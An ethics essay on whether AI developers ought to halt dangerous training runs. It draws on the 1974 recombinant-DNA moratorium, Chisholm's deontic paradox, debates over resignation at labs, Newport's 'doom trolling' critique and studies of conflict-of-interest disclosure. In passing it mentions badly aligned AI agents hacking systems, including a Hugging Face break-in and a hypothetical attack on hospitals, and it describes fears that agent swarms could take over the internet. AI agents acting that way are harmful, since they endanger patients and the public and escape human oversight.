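No leading developer has tried this, so one in five is only a guess. People might think a company that closed was making excuses for a failing business, though they would find that harder to believe of Anthropic, which has been profitable, than of a small company losing money. A less drastic option would be for the developer to stop training more capable models, keep selling the ones it has, and spend what it earns on safety research and on getting others to stop. That would still be expensive enough to be credible, and the company could start training again if nobody followed.

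Anthropic's main worry about stopping is that it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. But Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and a company that stopped training new models could study its existing ones for quite some time. It would also keep some influence. When researchers join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. After several years without a new model, a developer would probably have little left to teach anyone. The worry is therefore a stronger argument against leaving the field for good than against halting for six months.

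A developer afraid of stopping alone can promise to stop if the others do. If they refuse, it gives up almost nothing. If every company would rather they all stopped than all raced, exchanging such promises might be enough. But if each would most like to continue while the others stop, somebody will have to check that they keep their word and penalise those who don't. A useful promise would specify the activity to be stopped, the companies that have to join and the evidence that would count as joining.

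The appendix to Anthropic's policy is only partly a promise of this kind. The company undertakes to match its competitors' safety if all of them are careful, but not to stop training if they stop. One careless competitor releases it from this commitment, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence about competitors, which it expects will often be inadequate. Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, which is some reason to think other companies would make a stronger promise. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. But publishing the conditions under which it would stop is easy for a company and requires no deal with anyone, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing it.

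The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a halt to come before any agreement. Its proposal, set out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the group thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

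Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter. If so, even a careful race will fail, because the lead will run out before the safety research is finished. Competition would then be a reason to seek an agreement with China, and a halt that made one more likely would be valuable even if it prevented little harm directly. A halt by all the American companies would surely impress China more than a halt by one, so this argument supports government action more than it supports closing a single company.

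Lifland also estimates that a narrow halt achieves little. In the group's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept its new 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A developer that halts to gain time therefore has to stop much more than the start of its next run.

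### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have halted their own work and warned others of its dangers at the same time. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other researchers published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and growing it in bacteria. They feared that some of these bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from cancer-causing viruses. They said they would put off two kinds of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. They admitted that they had little evidence of harm and that the delay would hold up worthwhile work. Berg had already postponed his experiment to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

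As far as anyone knows, academic researchers respected the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. Later experience suggested that the danger was smaller than the signatories had feared, and one of them, James Watson, came to regret the moratorium. But the halt had delayed a few experiments for several months, which was a small sacrifice to find out how dangerous the work was.

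Berg and his colleagues stopped without waiting for an assurance that others would too. They were among the people best able to do the experiments, so when they stopped, some of the people most likely to replace any one of them had stopped as well. Giving up their own work also made their warning easier to believe.

Stopping was much easier for them than it would be for an AI developer. They gave up two kinds of experiment and could carry on with the rest of their research, while a developer that halted frontier training would give up the work its future business depends on. Most of them relied on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules that followed, and hardly any companies yet had money at stake. They also had a fairly good idea of what would make it safe to start again, which nobody yet has for training a much more capable AI model.

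Not everyone stopped. The Soviet Union was secretly beginning a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a letter in a scientific journal was not going to prevent it. But the Soviet programme didn't make it safer to grow tumour-virus DNA in a Stanford laboratory.

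## What a warning is worth when no halt will follow

Suppose competition doesn't excuse a developer from halting a dangerous AI system, but the developer keeps running it anyway. It should still warn people, just as a man on a pier who refuses to throw a drowning child a rope should at least shout to her about the ladder. In both cases, the warning doesn't make up for the refusal.

Philosophers call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that applies when one is already failing in another. For example, someone who carelessly crashes a borrowed car ought to pay for the repairs, though paying doesn't make the crash all right. Such duties are common, but they are surprisingly hard to state precisely without contradiction.

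### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963. *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go.

Now put a developer in Jones's place. On Friday it intends to start a training run in which its agents will probably break into hospitals' computers. On Monday it can sound an alarm that tells hospitals to disconnect from the internet for a week. Disconnecting would protect most patients from the agents, but it would also delay some treatment and cost about two lives. Suppose too that a halt would remove the danger completely, so that an alarm followed by a halt would only do harm. (Real halts usually leave some residual risk that is worth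 a warning.)

| What the developer does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Stays silent on Monday and halts on Friday | 0 |
| Sounds the alarm and halts | 2 |
| Sounds the alarm and trains | 40 |
| Stays silent and trains | 100 |

Four statements describe the developer's position:

1. It ought to halt.
2. If it halts, it ought not to sound the alarm.
3. If it doesn't halt, it ought to sound the alarm.
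4. It doesn't halt.

All four can clearly be true together. The trouble starts when one writes them in standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of duties, in which something is obligatory if it happens in every ideal situation. Let O mean "it ought to be that", h mean that the developer halts and a mean that it sounds the alarm, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". The most natural translation is:

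1. Oh
2. O(h → ¬a)
3. ¬h → Oa
4. ¬h

The first line means that the developer halts in every ideal situation, and the second means that it is silent in every ideal situation in which it halts. It is therefore silent in every ideal situation, which gives O¬a, a duty not to sound the alarm. But the third and fourth lines together give Oa, a duty to sound it. In this logic nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so four compatible statements have produced a contradiction.

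Translating the statements differently doesn't help. Writing the third like the second, as O(¬h → a), makes it true merely because the developer halts in every ideal situation. It would then be just as true that if the developer doesn't halt, it ought to hide the danger. Writing the second like the third instead, as h → O¬a, makes it true merely because the developer doesn't halt, and the claim that if it halts, it must sound the alarm would be true for the same reason. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, many systems of this kind either produce contradictions or fail to meet some other reasonable condition, such as keeping the four statements independent of one another.

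A better approach is to make the condition part of the duty. O(a | ¬h) means that, given that the developer doesn't halt, it ought to sound the alarm. This is true if the best situation without a halt includes an alarm. In the table, the best of the four rows is a silent halt, so the developer ought to halt. If it halts, it ought to stay silent, and if it doesn't, it ought to sound the alarm. These duties don't contradict each other, because the logic doesn't allow us to infer an unconditional duty to warn from the fact that the developer doesn't halt.

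This also explains why warning doesn't make up for failing to halt. The duty to halt comes from comparing all four rows, and it holds whichever row the developer ends up in. The developer was right to warn, which prevents 60 expected deaths, but a halt would also have prevented the other 40. A developer that warns and then trains has met its duty to warn but not its more important duty to halt, and one that trains in silence has met neither.

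Unlike the car crash, a training run continues after the developer first does wrong. The developer can stop it on any day it is running, so the duty to halt lasts until the danger has passed. If the developer doesn't halt the run, its warning to the hospitals must also include the date of the run and how the agents are likely to attack. The hospitals could fairly ask the developer to pay for the disruption.

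One might still ask what the developer unconditionally ought to do on Monday. Catharine Saint Croix and Richmond Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution, partly because even an unconditional "ought" depends on context. When a hospital manager says "they ought to warn us", she takes the run as given, which is reasonable because she can't stop it. The developer can't reasonably do the same, because it decides whether the run happens.

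### Professor Procrastinate

On Monday the developer has not yet failed to halt, but it knows that it will. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether a person's own predictable failure changes what she ought to do now. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper he will soon present to an employer. She is able to review it, but if she agrees to, she won't. If she agrees and reviews it, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will ask somebody else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, he will get no offer.

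Actualists think she should decline, because the student would in fact be better off if she did. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

In the hospital case, actualists think the developer should issue a warning on Monday, because it will train on Friday either way and the warning cuts expected deaths from 100 to 40. Possibilists think it should stay silent, because silence is part of the best plan, which ends with a halt. But if the developer stays silent and then trains anyway, it brings about the worst outcome in the table. A possibilist can rightly reply that the fault lies in Friday's decision and not in Monday's silence, but the expected deaths would still be 100.

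Actualism has the opposite weakness. It lets us expect less of a company that has less self-control. Suppose the developer argues on Friday that halting would be a mistake because after a month it would grow impatient, restart with fewer tests to make up the lost time, and cause 150 expected deaths. On a simple version of actualism, the developer then ought not to halt, so its own future recklessness excuses it. An actualist can add that the reckless restart would also be wrong, but the developer never has to answer for that, because it never halts.

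Some philosophers take a middle position. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with two "oughts", a moral one of the possibilist kind and a practical one that takes a person's shortcomings into account. Under the practical "ought", someone may have to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. On this view the developer morally ought to stay silent and halt, but since it won't halt, it practically ought to warn. Under Douglas Portmore's alternative, securitism, the only options that count are those a person could ensure by what she decides now. If, on Friday, the board could give outside evaluators a veto over the restart, it could ensure a careful restart, and its expected impatience would not excuse failing to halt.

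The hybrid view seems the best guide here. A developer that predicts it will behave badly has good reason to take precautions, such as warning people or giving up some of its own control, but not to deny that it ought to behave well. Predictions about competitors are different, because a developer doesn't choose what they do.

### What each person can stop

Even at a developer, most employees don't decide whether the company halts. An engineer who says "they will train it whatever I do" may be stating a fact she can't change, but a chief executive who says the same thing is mostly predicting his own behaviour.

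An engineer can stop her own work and occasionally more, as when someone shut down OpenAI's run by hand in September. Otherwise she can warn her managers, the board, the government or the public. If she refuses to work on a dangerous run and warns everyone she can, she may have done all that she owes. A director has only one vote, but she can also demand information and ask the board to decide. If she warns the public but never proposes a halt to the board, she hasn't done what she was best placed to do. A chief executive can normally order a halt the same day, though the board can overrule or dismiss him, so if he only warns, he is asking other people to do what he could do himself.

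*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September that more senior employees are more worried. If so, the most worried employees also have the most power to act, and giving a warning fulfills less of their duty than it would for employees with less power.

Employees have much more power together than alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company couldn't run without its researchers. Staff at several developers may be learning to use this power. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies. An engineer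 who can't stop a run alone should therefore find out how many of her colleagues would refuse to work on it.

### Leaving

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, which ends by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but a researcher could also answer it by staying and making demands.

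Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to say this, leaving two months before any of them would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still had a stake in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later. Fortune (2026) quoted a journalist's complaint that he had disclosed no secret information about either company. Fortune also pointed out that he hadn't told the public what to do.

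Those criticisms are fair, and they limit how useful the warning was to an ordinary reader. But Coxon's post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the companies' chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, also stopped helping to make the models more capable, which halted the one activity he controlled, even if Anthropic soon filled his place.

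Many of his colleagues shared his fears and stayed. In a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), he describes an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed those colleagues in an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that for years he played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to continue it,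 and he suspects that others are doing the same. He also has a reason to want them to leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. His interest in hiring them doesn't make him wrong, and he can offer them other work.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice during the Second World War. He joined the American-led Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter the Germans from using theirs. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left Los Alamos before the end of the year. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why others had stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

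Rotblat stopped his own work but warned nobody, because he had agreed to keep his reasons to himself. The project carried on without him, and the United States dropped two bombs the following August. His leaving did not prevent that, but he had a duty to refuse whether or not anyone joined him. His freedom from the project also turned out to be useful. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

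Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason as he did, and when it no longer applied, they found new reasons to continue. An AI researcher who stays because some competitors are less careful could test whether that is her real reason by asking herself whether she would leave if those competitors stopped.

### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, gives the fullest defence of working for a developer one believes is dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself might cause this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. But he also thinks developers can do valuable things that outsiders can't, such as studying frontier models and sharing credible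 evidence of danger. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he isn't sure.

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on that judgment. He says an employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so work at a harmful institution will usually be harmful. But one person's work can have a different effect from her employer's, and this is much more plausible for some jobs than for others. A researcher who tests whether a model is deceptive may make the company safer even if the company should not exist. A researcher who makes pretraining more efficient is helping to create the danger, and it is hard to see how good intentions would change that.

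The effect of resigning also depends on the kind of work. A pretraining researcher who resigns stops adding to a danger, but if the only person who understands a monitoring system resigns, the run may continue without that protection. Bengio's call is therefore most convincing when applied to people who make models more capable, although he addressed it to everyone who puts safety first.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) rejects the view, which he calls SURA, that careful companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, and that worried employees should quit. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he hopes the most careful companies will use their lead to stop together for some months and study how to make very advanced AI safe. That would require a lead and good safety teams, and both would be gone if everyone who worried had already left.

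This fallback works only if the companies do stop when the time comes, and Alexander lists ensuring that they will as one of its requirements. Carlsmith says he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. An employee who stays for the sake of a later halt should work to make it likely, for example by pressing for written conditions that outsiders can check.

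People who stay also become less able to judge whether they should. Carlsmith lists several ways this could happen to him, including the influence of colleagues, his salary and his shares, which he planned to accept for the time being. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely on most subjects, and he says that he would see a failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave. Most employees make no such arrangement. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that funding, status and jobs pull people who care about AI safety towards working with developers and away from criticising them. Even if each of those people has a good argument for being inside, there could still be far too few people outside.

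Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluators at METR, where he could still use what he had learned at Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers feel trapped. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He doubts that governments will restrain developers while outsiders can't see what they are building. Work like his could make other people's warnings easier to verify without making the models more capable.

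### Whether a company can claim to be helpless

Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In his October letter, he points out that Altman also spoke to the Council and said that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio accepts that chief executives are constrained by shareholders, profits and competitors, but thinks they don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

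Altman's description is the accurate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended training in the summer, so their officers evidently can stop it. A long halt would cost far more, but if they refused to pay for it, they would be unwilling to stop rather than unable.

People are more tempted to claim they were helpless when several of them share the power to halt. Imagine a board of seven directors, each of whom privately thinks the company should halt and expects the other six to disagree. Nobody proposes it, and the company continues, although the vote would have been unanimous. The company can't claim it was unable to stop, because any four directors could have stopped it. A director may be honest when she says she expected to lose, but that isn't a good excuse, since she could have found out by asking. If she does ask and loses, she has a much better claim to have done her part, and she can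 then resign or tell the government what she knows.

A chief executive may fear that the board would dismiss him for ordering a halt. The board might, but the directors would then have to restart the run themselves and take responsibility for it. Losing his job is also a weaker excuse for him than for a bystander.

Shareholders do not make a halt impossible either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. If the directors honestly and carefully judged that a halt was necessary to prevent deaths, a shareholder who sued over it would have a weak case. Shareholders with enough votes could replace the directors, but until they did, the directors could still order a halt.

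A company might really lose control over whether to halt, for instance if a government ordered it to keep training a model for the armed forces. Its warning should then name the government, so that the people in danger know whom to ask for a halt. If the company's officers could still order a halt, an honest warning has to name them.

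## Whether public warnings excuse continued development

A warning is more honest when it names the people who could order a halt, but it may also make it easier for them not to order one, because a company that has admitted a danger can seem to have dealt with it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks such warnings don't excuse continued development, and in June 2026 he asked developers to stop issuing them. He calls it "doom trolling" when a company solemnly describes the harm its products may do and then acts as if it were helpless to prevent it.

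Newport lost patience when Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June. Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors and called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). In his New York Times essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic wasn't offering to pause by itself and would keep going at full speed as long as the least cautious developers did.

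### Newport's dilemma

The essay's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that warns of catastrophe either believes there is a real chance that its systems will cause one, or it doesn't.
2. If it believes this, it must immediately stop any work that might bring the catastrophe closer, and use all its resources to make other developers stop.
3. If it doesn't believe this, it is exploiting people's fear, perhaps to make its technology seem more powerful before a stock-market listing, attract engineers or win regulations that hold back smaller competitors.
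4. So a developer that warns of catastrophe and carries on is acting indefensibly, whatever it believes.

Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing because automotive technology was too important and inevitable to slow down. In Newport's blog post *Dear AI Companies*, Ford instead blames the existence of "less cautious" carmakers.

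Carmakers do warn the public that their vehicles may catch fire. In 2021 General Motors told owners of its Chevrolet Bolt to park outdoors because the battery might ignite. The warning made sense because it protected owners until they could get a new battery. GM also recalled every Bolt it had sold and stopped making the car for more than six months. Newport thinks no reasonable company would act like the Ford in his example. Its behavior is absurd because it keeps building the trucks, not because it warns people about them.

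The comparison is weaker as a reply to the competition defence. Ford knows how to build a truck that doesn't burn, and another company's burning trucks would pose little danger to Ford's customers, whereas a competitor's AI model might endanger everyone. In an interview published as PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport answers that no accepted principle of product safety lets a company release something harmful because another country is releasing it too. That is true of ordinary products, but it leaves open whether a halt would make anyone safer.

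### Whether developers believe their warnings

Much of the public argument has been about whether such warnings are sincere. Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it published the June report, and observers linked the two (Fudan University, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the report was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

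The timing is poor evidence, however. Newport told PBS that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic retreated from their predictions of mass white-collar unemployment around the time their companies began talking to bankers about going public. If plans to go public can explain both why companies warn of danger and why they play it down, the timing doesn't reveal much about their motives.

There is better evidence that many insiders mean what they say. Hubinger wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Newport quotes this with horror in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes people who work with unreleased models every week and regard the danger as "a clear reality, not hype". Such statements are easy to make, but Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to say much the same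 thing.

Newport told PBS that the main cause is probably Silicon Valley's culture, where people find it normal to discuss machines replacing humanity. If so, most of them aren't lying, and his case against them depends on the second premise. A sincere warning can also be profitable. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise the technology's power whether or not the speaker believes it.

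### A danger that careful work could make small

Amodei believes his warnings but denies that he must stop. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the size of the risks depends on what developers and governments do, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". People accept similar reasoning about smallpox. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the live virus, which could kill millions of people if it escaped. Their staff can believe in that danger and still think it right to continue if the containment is good enough.

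Newport's second premise is therefore too strong, because people don't always have to stop an activity they believe could go terribly wrong. But Amodei's claim is about what developers could achieve, and a developer has to justify the risk it actually imposes. Suppose a model would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without good safeguards and a 0.1 percent risk with them, and the developer has an 80 percent chance of getting the safeguards right. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2 percent. That is about twenty times the risk with good safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the developer gets them wrong.

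The safeguards also have to be ready in time. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Careful work might still succeed, but a developer can't use safeguards it hopes to invent later to justify a training run now.

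A developer also cannot be the only judge of its own evidence. Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, focused on that sentence because in it Amodei admits that a long report can be incomplete. Amodei's remedy is to bring in embedded evaluators, which is a good start.

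In September Newport suggested a narrower halt. He blamed the summer's hacking incidents on one kind of agent, which has hacking tools and few limits, uses a model without its usual safeguards, and runs unsupervised for days. He wants companies to stop making such agents more powerful, and thinks this would cost them almost no revenue. This seems optimistic, since long unsupervised work is a large part of what developers hope to sell. The proposal reflects his view, set out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that the trouble lies in the eccentric methods of a few companies and not in AI progress itself. But it is a fair challenge to Amodei, because if the risk depends on how careful developers are, they should be able to say which experiments they can't yet run carefully enough.

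### How a sincere warning can give cover

Newport accuses developers who don't believe their own warnings of "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich shareholders. But a developer can also launder its conduct with sincere warnings, by using them to make continued dangerous activity look acceptable when they haven't made it so. To show this, a critic needs evidence that the warnings have made people object less but haven't reduced the danger enough to justify that response.

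A speaker's sincerity does not determine whether a warning makes continued development seem acceptable. A truck driver who sounds her horn may sincerely hope that the children in the road will get out of the way, even as the horn makes her passenger feel easier about her not braking. A company that exaggerated a danger to impress investors would be lying, but if the lie frightened the government into shutting the company down, it would not have made continued development seem acceptable.

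One way laundering could work is by leading people to treat everyone who heard about the danger as having accepted it. That would be a mistake when nobody can avoid the danger, because hearing a warning doesn't by itself take away someone's right to complain. The best evidence of such laundering would be a developer's lawyers citing the company's published warnings against someone its model had hurt, or a jury blaming the victim for ignoring them. Newport expects the opposite, that injured people will use the warnings to prove that the company knew of the danger.

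A warning can also shift attention from what the company should do to what the government should do. According to Fortune (2026), the employees who asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, people with considerable influence over their own companies' pace. Some of what developers want does require a government, such as permission for competitors to coordinate or inspections of companies that refuse to take part. But if a developer asked the state to require something the developer could already do alone, then cited the state's inaction as its reason for not doing it, that would be evidence of laundering. The evidence would be stronger if the developer also lobbied to weaken the requirement.

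A developer may also gain a reputation for candour, and people may then trust it with work they would not trust to others. Newport thinks Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos from the public strengthened its brand as the safety-conscious company. Some of that reputation was deserved, because Anthropic did restrict the model. Researchers could test for the undeserved part by telling two groups the same facts about a developer's risks and precautions, but showing only one group the chief executive's warning. If the group that saw the warning were more willing to let the company continue, the warning itself would be reducing opposition to its work.

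Finally, warnings may affect the people who do the work. An engineer who has helped to publish a frank report may feel that she has done her part and object less to the next training run. Anonymous surveys before and after a report could provide evidence of this, as could internal records showing that managers approved riskier runs once they had disclosed the risks. Newport has asked Congress to investigate how the companies choose their experiments and why they didn't stop after the first hacking incident (*It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, 2026), and such an investigation might uncover those records. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against this effect, because he left a company that was unusually open about the danger.

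### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

The best-known experiments on whether admitting a problem makes people behave worse are about conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to value jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and advisers in only one of those two groups had to reveal this.

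The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. To check whether the last group simply believed the jars were worth more, the researchers also paid all the advisers for an accurate private estimate. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual standards in psychology. But it comes from only 43 advisers, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

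Disclosure also failed to protect the estimators. They discounted the advice somewhat more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested the question again with more realistic tasks in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In a house-price study with 261 participants, also described in Cain's dissertation, each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed it $255,000. As in the first study, estimators earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

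There are two likely explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel less obliged to be fair to someone they have warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises a follow-up in which participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict of interest. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a warning can make the same conduct seem more acceptable.

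Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a game in which participants chose between two dice, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers won a prize only if the participant picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52 percent of participants took it if the conflict was hidden and 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. So even if a developer's warnings made the public trust it less, people might still go along with what the developer wanted. But the pressure was much weaker when someone other than the adviser secretly revealed the conflict, and most people never have to refuse a developer in person.

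*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three studies by other researchers who found that disclosure can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build reputations and the people they advised later learned the true values. Church and Kuang found less when the people advised could penalise bad advice. Sah found less among advisers who worked under a medical norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for example, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly a lie, whereas most biased experts can claim they believed what they said.

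Competition may also help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Moral licensing

Psychologists use the term moral licensing for behaving worse after doing something good. In three experiments published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people were more willing to express attitudes that might seem prejudiced once they had shown that they weren't prejudiced. In one, students who had been given the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more likely to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, participants who had picked a woman or a Black applicant for one job were more likely to reject a member of the same group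 for a second job.

Later studies suggest that the effect is small. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to print positive results. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this using two methods, one of which reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

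The newest meta-analysis is *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025). In an earlier version, Rotella, Jung and Chinn also estimated the overall effect at 0.18 and found strong support for it only when other people were watching. An effect that small is hard to notice. A random person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

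Some large experiments have found no effect. In two preregistered studies with 2,143 and 2,228 participants, Giurge and colleagues let Democrats endorse a woman for president, then asked them about a stereotypically masculine job. The endorsement didn't make them favour men for the job. Repeating the original experiments may settle the question better than averaging their results again. Donnelly (2024) describes a Berkeley project in which 22 doctoral students searched 224 articles for studies to replicate.

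### From students to companies

These experiments are some evidence about how an engineer might feel, but much weaker evidence about how a company decides. The person who writes a developer's warning may not be the person who approves the next training run, and a manager can't easily feel licensed by a colleague's good deed. Companies have lawyers, boards and competitors, and they decide over months, whereas the students decided in minutes for a few dollars. A group might correct one member's bias, or its members might reassure each other that they had been open about the risks.

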